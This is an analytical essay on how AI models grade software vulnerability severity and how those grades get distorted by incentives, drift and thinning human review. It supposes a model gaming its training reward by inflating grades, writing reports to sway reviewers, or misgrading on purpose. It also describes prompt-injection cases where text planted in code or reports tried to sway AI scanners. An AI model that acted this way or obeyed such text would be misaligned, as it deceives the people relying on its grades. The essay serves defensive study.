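All of these calculations treat findings as separate, but an attacker can combine them. Suppose one bug in a web application lets any logged-in user read private data, including an administrator's login token. Counting only the direct harm, CVSS version 3 scores it 6.5, which is Medium. A second bug lets an administrator alter records that should be permanent, and it scores 4.9, also Medium. With the stolen token, any logged-in user can alter the records as well as read the data. A single flaw that allowed both would score 8.1, which is High. Each grade is reasonable by itself, but a gate that keeps only findings rated High or above would discard both bugs.

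Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview built attacks like this from real code, combining low-severity bugs that would normally sit unnoticed in a backlog into a single, more severe exploit. Other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs but didn't finish the attack. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* that the tests covered more than 50 collections of code. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic's biggest concern in its internal testing was this ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for complete attacks.

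Looking for combinations of bugs only at the end of a search may be too late. *ChainAgent* (2026) examined 386 real exploit chains against web applications and used them to design an AI agent that finds new ones. For each bug, the agent considers what an attacker needs beforehand and what they gain, then works backward from each need to find other code that could meet it. Some links in a chain are ordinary features that help an attacker but aren't vulnerabilities, so they would never get a severity grade. When the agent searched for bugs and chains together, it found relevant vulnerabilities that it missed when it found bugs first and linked them afterward. In 30 real applications, the researchers documented 20 vulnerabilities and 13 chains, nine of which let an attacker run their own code on the server.

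A random audit would almost never catch such a combination. If it samples 300 of 16,817 findings, the chance of including both findings in a particular pair is about 1 in 3,000. Auditors could instead choose whole projects at random and review all the rejected findings in each together. But findings from the same project tend to resemble one another, so the same number of reviews would give a less precise estimate of the overall rate.

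People can't check every combination either. A project with 45 findings, like curl, has 990 possible pairs and 14,190 possible sets of three. Software could narrow these down by matching what one bug gives an attacker with what another requires, if the developer keeps the rejected findings and records both facts for each.

Looking for chains could also make overstatement worse, since models already tend to count harm that an attacker might do later. A chain is more credible if the model names the second bug and somebody can test whether the two work together. Until somebody tests it, each bug can keep its own grade, with a link so that a reviewer who opens one also sees the other.

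## Who can push a grade up or down

Thresholds and audits deal with honest mistakes. But some people benefit from a wrong grade, and many of them supply the text, code or data that a model bases its grade on.

| Party | Usual direction | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bug hunters who earn more for severe flaws | Up | The report and the evidence in it |
| Vendors and maintainers | Down | The final grade, and often whether a flaw gets a CVE |
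| AI companies | Up for other people's flaws, down for their own | The model, its training and the published counts |
| Authors of malicious code | Down | Comments and other text in the code |
| People who post about a CVE | Up | Web mentions and public exploit code |

### Bug hunters and the price of "Critical"

Until January 2026, curl paid $500 for reporting a Low flaw and up to $10,000 for a Critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's view that people labeled every report critical because of the top reward.

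The arithmetic favors exaggeration. Suppose a reporter calls a Low flaw Critical, and reviewers believe it with probability *q*. If they otherwise correct the grade and pay the usual $500, the reporter can expect:

500 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q = 500 + 9,500q

That is more than the $500 for an honest report whenever *q* is above zero. If the project paid nothing for an exaggerated report, the expected payment would be $10,000*q*, and exaggerating would pay only if reviewers accepted the inflated grade more than 5% of the time. But competent people often differ by a severity level, so this rule would also penalize reporters who had graded honestly.

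curl dropped the payments altogether. According to daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog, which Stenberg writes, the team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but under 5% in 2025. Submissions fell sharply after the bounty ended. curl had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, though, so the money may not have been the cause. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, hadn't seen a similar rise in reports. Within months curl was getting twice as many reports as in 2025, and they were much better.

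Reporters kept exaggerating severity after the payments ended. In October, Stenberg wrote that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and that the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions from recent years below High. Reporters still get public credit for a serious flaw, which may matter more than $500 to someone building a reputation.

Language models make it easier to exaggerate. In his talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, which Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said that a reporter can ask a model to make a problem sound horrible, and it will. Another model may then read the report. *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes how HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, uses an AI agent to estimate how likely each report to its own program is to be valid. The models in Feng's tests readily counted harm that a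 reporter had only speculated about, so a reporter could raise the grade without lying.

Some reporters do lie. In May 2025, curl received a report of a flaw in its code for HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but the function it named doesn't exist in curl, and the debugging output was made up. Stenberg says such reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but the case shows why reviewers should run a proof of concept themselves instead of just reading the evidence.

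### Vendors and maintainers

A vendor has reasons to prefer a low grade. A Critical flaw brings bad publicity, and some customers' contracts require a fix within days. The vendor also knows facts that outsiders don't, such as how customers configure the product, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a downgrade is justified.

In the documented cases, vendors mostly said little about a flaw rather than grading it too low. *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw in one of Amazon's coding assistants. Amazon fixed it in August 2025 and said it would not issue an advisory or a CVE. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for reports of flaws in their AI agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. Anthropic raised the severity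 score of its flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the researcher $100.

A vendor may see little point in an advisory if customers get the fix automatically. But EPSS and KEV cover only flaws with CVEs, so leaving a flaw unannounced can keep it out of other people's triage queues more effectively than giving it a low grade.

Overworked maintainers have a different motive, because each confirmed vulnerability means an advisory, a CVE and work for everyone who uses the software. Stenberg writes that curl is gradually raising its requirements for a Low rating, and that he personally aims to turn down more reports of flaws that don't hurt any real users. This is a reasonable response to a flood of trivial findings, but it makes the standard for judging models' grades depend partly on how busy the maintainers are.

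curl has opened its decisions to challenge. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can argue for a different grade. The CVE program also has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, somebody else can assign one. Nor does the team always choose the lower grade. It rated a memory flaw High after an Anthropic researcher found it with the company's scanner, even though the team thought an attack would most likely just crash the program.

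Someone who mistakes a High flaw for a Medium one and files it on the public tracker will reveal it to attackers before a fix exists. Stenberg considers this unlikely because, in his experience, reporters don't understate severity. But his experience is with people, including people using AI tools, and Anthropic's November table shows that models sometimes do understate it.

### AI companies

A company that sells a model for finding vulnerabilities gets attention by reporting many severe ones. It also controls the model's instructions, chooses the reviewers and decides which numbers to publish.

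Wording can inflate a count of vulnerabilities without changing any grade. In November, Anthropic sent curl an automated e-mail with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The curl team accepted five, so repeating the number in the subject line would have overstated the total ninefold.

The evidence doesn't suggest that Anthropic inflates its grades across the board. Its scanner rated all but one of those findings Low, and the company itself published the May figures on how many grades reviewers had lowered. If it inflated grades, it would also lose the cooperation of maintainers, who are free to leave. Still, the reviewers are Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic chooses which comparisons to release.

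Readers can protect themselves by asking for grades that reviewers have confirmed instead of the model's own, and for the number of findings that reviewers rejected or downgraded. It would help more if someone outside the company chose which findings to check.

### Text addressed to the model

A model that grades code also reads the comments and other text in it, and the author may have written that text for the model. In one of at least two observed cases, the security company Koi found a malicious package in late 2025 on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package copied the name and description of a popular tool and stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. It also contained a sentence, which the program never used, telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate. People had downloaded the package almost 17,000 times, but Koi doesn't know whether the text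 ever fooled a scanner.

In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers found a script on the company's platform containing thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. They then added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that the notices lowered detection in some conditions, especially for one of the cheaper models, but that very heavy repetition made several models more suspicious.

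Both of these texts were meant to make code look safe, but a researcher has shown that planted text can also raise a grade. According to the security startup Gray Swan, a report containing text that people couldn't see led HackerOne's AI assistant to recommend a critical rating and a top-tier bounty in February 2024. That assistant is now almost three years old, so the demonstration doesn't show that the same attack would work today.

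### How easily do models fall for it?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability. Some versions had comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. With these comments, detection rates changed by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

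In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the information around the code rather than the comments in it. Besides the earlier scan's verdict, which swayed all eight models, they varied the task wording and whether the author was a senior security engineer or a new hire. Average susceptibility, based on the gap in verdicts between the reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for the task wording, 23.5% for the earlier scan's verdict and 18.4% for the author. In a simulated code-review system, false background information made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

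The kind of flaw explains part of the difference. Thornton used flaws that conventional scanning tools could also detect. Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those a model can spot from a familiar pattern. Thornton also tested only fixed comments, not attackers who revise their text after seeing the result. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which repeated revision hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems.

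These experiments measured whether models found a flaw, not how they graded it. Severity grades may well be easier to influence, because they depend on facts that often aren't in the code, such as who can reach the flaw. When those facts are missing, nothing in the code contradicts a false claim about them.

False reassurances seem to do more damage than false alarms. In the main experiments in *Trusting the Tool*, models judged vulnerable and patched versions of the same functions, with notes from a program-analysis tool. Notes falsely stating that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. Notes falsely stating that an existing check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Across seven further models, false reassurances moved verdicts toward the note's claim by an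 average of 16 points more than false alarms did.

Pushing a grade down is worse for a severity gate than pushing it up, because a false reassurance can keep a finding below the gate, where nobody sees the text that misled the model.

### Defending the model against planted text

Telling the model to ignore suspicious text is the easiest defense, but it doesn't work reliably. These prompts failed to stop the attack in Shahriar's tests. In *Trusting the Tool*, the most promising instruction described the tool's reassurances as claims to verify, but it didn't help when the researchers tried it on new code.

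Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before the model reads it. This should stop text like the notices Cloudflare found, but Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models miss more flaws, because ordinary comments also help them understand the code. It also can't remove false claims from a bug report, where most of what the model reads is text.

Checking each claim separately is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* had a model compare each note with the code in a separate request, then showed the refuted notes to the model making the judgment. On 300 pairs of functions not used to develop the method, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring and didn't lower it when they were true. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

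Thornton's best defense was to give the models the findings of conventional scanning tools. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the flaws they had missed. The test favored this method, since the tools could detect every flaw in it. The result is also consistent with the other study if the models use the tools' warnings as places to look but check any statement that the code is safe.

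### Raising an exploit forecast from outside

EPSS uses public signals that outsiders can create, though it doesn't read reports as a language model does. In a small test described in *Exploiting Trusted Systems* (2024), Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, chose an obscure vulnerability from 2017 that had no public exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub. After he posted machine-written tweets about it and published an empty file labeled as an exploit, its EPSS score rose from 0.1% to 0.14%, moving it from the 41st percentile of all vulnerabilities to the 51st.

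The jump in rank sounds more serious than it is. A score of 0.14% means about a 1 in 700 chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which is still far below a 10% cutoff. The flaw passed so many others because many CVEs have tiny scores. Ikar tested one vulnerability and created both signals at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. He acknowledges that something else may have changed the score, though it had changed only once before, over a year earlier. The test also doesn't show how far a flaw just below a cutoff would move.

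EPSS has since added new inputs, which Empirical Security lists in *Introducing EPSS v4*. They include web mentions from hundreds of sources and public reports from HackerOne, both of which outsiders can influence. Version 4 also added attack evidence from malware and individual computers, which is much harder to fake than a tweet. For version 5, Empirical Security improved the software that detects and classifies published exploit code. That may help it discount an empty file, but the company presents the change as a gain in accuracy and doesn't mention manipulation.

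Regular retraining also offers some protection. Each time EPSS is retrained, the weight of a signal depends on how often attacks have followed it. If people published thousands of fake exploits and no attacks followed, the next version would probably give exploit code less weight. That would limit the manipulation but also make genuine exploit code less useful as a warning.

Outsiders can add signals more easily than remove them, so most manipulation would raise scores and waste defenders' time. An attacker who wants a low score can keep an exploit private, which attackers already have good reason to do. Ikar advises organizations to investigate sudden changes in a score. A person can usually tell within minutes whether a supposed exploit contains any code.

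### What training rewards

Training can give a model the same incentive that a bounty gives a person. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the score rises when a reviewer accepts a finding or grades it High, the model can score higher by finding more severe bugs or by describing ordinary bugs more alarmingly. Training will reinforce whichever works, and the developer would see more High findings in either case.

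This follows from how the training works, but it doesn't show that any company's severity grades have gone wrong this way. The ExploitGym benchmark gives a related example of a score that counts the wrong thing. Mythos Preview used a different bug from the intended one in nearly a third of its successes, and training on that score alone would have rewarded those successes as much as the rest.

Training on past grades can also pass human incentives on to a model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 4,041 bounty reports, including 821 from Huntr, where the researcher and the vendor agree on a score. They concede that negotiated scores "can inherit the narrative". For example, Huntr's score for the e-mail flaw in their trial included the disputed account takeover and was far above the NVD's. A model trained on such scores learns the outcome of the negotiations, even when the reporter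 prevailed only by being more persistent.

A better reward would pay for accuracy in both directions. The developer could ask the model for the probability *f* that a reviewer will grade the finding High or Critical, and then apply a penalty of (1 − *f*)² if the reviewer does and *f*² if not. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is:

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

This is lowest when *f* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Exaggerating a grade no longer pays.

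But the model may also be able to change *p*, the probability of a high grade. When it states the true probability, its expected penalty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a finding with a 50% chance of a high grade and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. If the model also writes the report the reviewer reads, it can reduce its penalty by writing more persuasively. The reviewer should therefore grade from the code and a reproduced attack before reading the model's account. A capable model might also misgrade findings deliberately, which is another reason not to let it choose which grades people check.

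### Rules for the grader

Grading only demonstrated harm would remove most of the reward for speculation, but applied literally, the rule would grade some serious flaws too low. Two of the reports in Feng's trial described flaws that let an attacker run commands, and careful researchers often prove such a flaw with something harmless, like a ten-second delay or an empty file. Feng and colleagues suggest grading the capability an attacker holds right after using the flaw, which here is the ability to run commands. CVSS doesn't define that point, so an organization would have to write its own rule. It would also need a separate rule for flaws like wolfSSL's nonce reuse, which Claude found by reading the code and hadn't reproduced.

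A structured report lets a reviewer check each claim against evidence. A tester can easily check a claim that the attack needs no account by running it without one. Checking a claim about harm takes more judgment, and Feng's team lists automatic detection of overstated fields as an open problem. In the meantime, they recommend that a person review any High or Critical grade that depends on a chain of further harm, a change of Scope or missing facts. This would catch many exaggerated grades, but it wouldn't catch grades that are too low.

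Separating the finder from the grader removes the most direct conflict of interest. A bounty program can assign grading to people with no stake in the payment, and an AI company can avoid rewarding its grading model for the number of severe findings. But independent graders may know less about the software. CISA had nothing to gain from curl's grades, and it still rated one of curl's Low flaws Critical until Stenberg objected. An independent grader needs information from the maintainers about how people use the software, and should check it before accepting their grade.

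Random audits guard against all of these parties if none of them can predict which findings the auditors will pick. The sample has to include the grades that vendors lowered and the findings that nobody published. Anthropic's public ledger would be a poor source for the sample because most candidates had no entry there in November.

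## Why a grading system loses accuracy over time

A grading system can lose accuracy even if nobody tampers with it. In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security wrote that EPSS version 3's accuracy had "slowly and just slightly degraded" in the two years after its release in March 2023, though it still easily beat version 2. The announcement doesn't quantify the loss, but some changes in version 4 suggest causes. The maintainers dropped a handful of data sources that had stopped updating and added a backup for the details they took from the NVD.

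EPSS's maintainers could notice a slow decline in its accuracy because they keep checking its forecasts against recorded attacks. A model's severity grades have no such test, and they probably go out of date faster.

### When the model is replaced

AI companies release new models every few months and eventually retire the old ones, so an organization that relies on a model's grades will eventually have to switch to a new model. Even if the new model is better overall, a severity gate tuned to the old one may no longer work as intended.

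A new model version could change which findings reviewers read. In Anthropic's May figures, Mythos Preview had graded 6,202 of 23,019 findings High or Critical. Suppose reviewers read only findings with those grades. If the new version downgraded one in ten of the 6,202 to Medium, about 620 findings would go unread. At the 62.4% confirmation rate, about 390 of those would be serious, or fewer if the new version mainly downgraded doubtful findings. If it raised one in ten of the lower-rated findings to High, reviewers would have 1,682 more findings to read, a 27% increase.

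Differences between models can be much larger than this. When Feng's team gave eight models the same 240 bug reports, one rated 2 of them Critical and another rated 46. Those two models weren't successive versions of the same model, though, and successive versions may agree more closely. Anthropic could measure this by having each new Claude model regrade old findings, but its public ledger shows only one Claude grade per finding. Anthropic's November total of 37,966 candidates combines findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anyone who applies May's 62.4% to the High and Critical grades in that total assumes that these models all grade alike.

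Users can also miss an update. EPSS version 4 replaced version 3 in March 2025, but in April 2026 Mertens still described version 3 as the current model. He also published a script that labels a flaw medium at a score of 10%, high at 50% and critical at 90%. An organization with fixed cutoffs like these may get more or fewer alerts after an update, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

### When serious bugs become rarer

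Suppose a model flags 80% of serious findings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If *s* is the share of findings that are serious, the share of flagged findings that are serious (the efficiency) is:

0.8 × s / (0.8 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s))

The table shows what happens when the pile grows but the number of serious bugs doesn't:

| Findings | Serious | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Efficiency |
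|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 25,000 | 500 (2%) | 400 | 1,225 | 25% |

The model is exactly as good in the second row as in the first, but reviewers have to read 1,625 findings instead of 875 to find the same 400 serious bugs. A developer who saw only the efficiency might conclude that the model had got worse and raise the threshold, which would hide more of the serious bugs.

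Anthropic's search method could produce this effect by itself. Carlini and colleagues search the most promising files first, so later findings in a project come from less promising files. Anthropic had also reported findings to 680 projects by November, up from 281 in May, and the newer projects may differ from the earlier ones.

### Are exploited flaws a shrinking share?

Published flaws give some idea of how the mix is changing. Security companies report that disclosures have grown much faster than exploitation, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and Rapid7:

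| Source | Periods compared | Published CVEs | Newly listed as exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, reported by Hinton | 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 | High and Critical up 100% | About level, at 40 |

Microsoft's monthly releases are an extreme case. They averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories before June, then contained 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). Attackers had exploited three of the flaws in the September release and one in October's.

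Empirical Security gives a higher growth figure in *Hay and Needles*, where it says disclosures have more than tripled this year. That matches the growth in the monthly pace but not in the annual total, which the company says elsewhere has doubled. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, counted 57,883 CVEs from January through August, and the total had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The pace after August was therefore about 16,000 a month, a little over three times January's.

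By Google's count, however, exploitation may have grown nearly as fast as disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a September report in which the company's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%.

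The counts also have problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Garrity warns that attacks often begin months after a CVE appears, so the newest flaws have had little time to be added to a list of exploited ones. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the ratio of exploited to published CVEs because more organizations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number published without increasing the danger. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* similarly attributes some of the growth to reclassifying old risks in a form people can count.

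Even if a smaller share of CVEs is being exploited, the share that is serious may not be falling. In Rapid7's data, the number of High and Critical CVEs doubled in a year, roughly matching the growth Talos reports for all CVEs. The 2026 figures are therefore fairly good evidence that a rule for predicting attacks needs rechecking, but much weaker evidence that High-severity bugs are a smaller share of what a severity filter has to check.

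The share of serious bugs may also change again. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. New code would then make up more of what a model checks, and its different kinds of mistakes could change the 80% and 5% rates too.

### When attackers get better

A reviewer who calls a bug "hard to exploit" means hard for the people and tools of that time. Consider again the flaw that lets anyone on the internet alter a server's data, which scores 7.5 (High) under CVSS version 3. If the attack needed special preparation, Attack Complexity would be High instead of Low, and the score would be 5.9 (Medium). But if a later model could do the preparation in minutes, a scorer could reasonably change that answer to Low and raise the grade to High. The same code would have become more dangerous. (CVSS also counts conditions that no attacker controls, such as an unusual configuration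 on the victim's machine, and better models wouldn't remove those.)

The jump in working Firefox exploits suggests that models have improved fast enough for this to matter within months. Carlini's team saw a similar jump on a much wider range of software. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step only once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of what the program did next, on ten targets.

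Attackers have begun to use AI for this kind of work. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the exploit was developed with AI, and this was the first such case it had identified. Its researchers also suspect that attackers use models to compare software before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers can now move quickly once a flaw is disclosed. After a security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups had joined within seven. The case doesn't show that they needed AI to move that fast.

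The overall change is more modest. Garrity found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of new CVEs exploited within 31 days was about 200, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. We would expect that number to have risen if AI had made exploitation much easier for most attackers by June.

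Low grades need rechecking more than high ones, because a bug that becomes easier to exploit will otherwise stay near the bottom of the queue. Anthropic could use each stronger model it develops to retest the FFmpeg and virtual machine flaws, which looked hard to exploit in April. A developer with thousands of such bugs could start with those graded low mainly because they seemed hard to exploit.

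### When human scores become scarce

Testing a model's grades requires human grades to compare them with. Researchers such as Dixit and Pan took theirs from the NVD. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog that began in early 2024 still grew. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said at a conference in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

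When NIST announced its narrower priorities, it also said it would stop routinely scoring a flaw's severity if the organization that submitted the CVE had already done so. Researchers who used to have two scores for the same flaw may now have only one, from a vendor that might prefer a low score. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It will reanalyze a modified record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis, so some old scores may stay in place after the facts behind them have changed.

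The scores that NIST still adds will mostly be for flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that matters to the government. A model could grade those accurately and still misgrade flaws in an obscure library that nobody at NIST has looked at. Scoring individual flaws on request won't make the set representative.

NIST says it is developing automated systems to cope with the volume. It doesn't say whether these will use language models, but vendors, maintainers and scoring agencies all have an obvious reason to let a model draft their scores. Suppose a model agrees with human scorers 70% of the time, and the same model wrote 40% of the scores in a test set. If it always repeats its own answers, its measured accuracy will be:

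0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

The model would seem 12 points better without having improved. A different model would gain less, but probably still something, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Training on such scores would also teach new models the old models' errors. Organizations that publish scores could prevent much of this by marking the scores a model assigned, so that testers can leave them out.

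### When people check less

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors manually validated every bug report before Anthropic sent it to a maintainer. In May, 1,129 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's check. By November 2, that number had risen to 3,225, or 63% of the 5,087 reports.

Anthropic says on its dashboard that it sends some findings directly to maintainers "without the same independent check", and that this "also happens when maintainers specifically request" them. The "also" implies that maintainers didn't request all 3,225 of these reports. Anthropic warns that the reports may contain false positives, but it doesn't break them down by reason or date the change. The dashboard therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its April promise to announce any such change in advance.

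A shortage of reviewers can't be the whole reason. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had come through them. So more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not been sent, while 3,225 unchecked ones had. Some of the 4,000 may be duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, and Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed reports of others.

There are good arguments for sending findings directly. Some maintainers would rather have a raw report now than a polished one in several months. The curl team found a real problem in 41 of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, so unchecked reports can be worth reading.

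Direct reports provide less evidence about the model's grades. The maintainer may be the only person who grades the finding, and may see Claude's grade first. Some maintainers won't grade it at all. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, leaving more than a quarter unacknowledged.

The people who still review reports may have less time for each one. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, argues that AI has made submitting a bug report almost effortless, so both useful and useless reports have increased about tenfold. He thinks the increase is breaking triage queues because they were built to miss nothing. A tired reviewer is more likely to accept the grade already on the report, which would make the model look more accurate.

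Trust in the model can speed up this decline. If its grades look good, a company has a reason to cut back on review, and then has less evidence to show that the grades have got worse.

### Monitoring the grades

A developer can detect changes in the model with a fixed test set of a few hundred findings that several people have graded independently. Every new version of the model grades the same findings, so a change in the results must come from the model, its instructions or random variation between runs. Running each version several times shows how much of the change is random.

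The developer should compare the grades on individual findings as well as the total scores. Two versions could each grade 320 of 400 findings correctly and still give different grades to 60 of them. For a severity gate, the most important number is how many serious findings the new version moves below the gate.

A fixed set of test findings becomes less useful with age. Once a flaw is public, later models may have seen its published score in training, which would make them seem to improve. Developers can also adjust the model's instructions until it does well on those particular findings. Developers should keep the set private, replace findings as they become public, and have both the old and new versions of the grading system grade the replacements.

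The test set also quickly stops resembling current work. In June, FIRST's forecasters expected about 66,000 CVEs for the whole year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), and CISA had counted more than 67,000 by late September. If a model's findings change as quickly, a test set from the spring won't show how well the model grades what it finds in the autumn.

To detect a loss of accuracy, the developer can draw a random sample of new accepted and rejected findings each month and have people grade them without seeing the model's grades. Small changes take many reviews to detect. Reviewers would need to grade about 2,300 rejected findings in each of two months to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share that are serious. Most developers will have to combine several months of reviews, so they may not notice a gradual decline in accuracy for a long time.

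If the model's score on the fixed set holds steady while the audit results get worse, the likely cause is a change in the findings. But the reviewers' standards may have changed, as curl's did when the team raised its requirements for a Low rating. To check this, the developer can include some unmarked old findings in each audit. If the reviewers tend to grade those lower than before, their standards have probably changed.

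Before switching to a new model, a developer can also run it alongside the old one on incoming findings and have people review the ones that only one model would send through the gate. This takes little extra review and shows what the switch would change. It won't catch serious bugs that both models grade too low, so the random audits have to continue.
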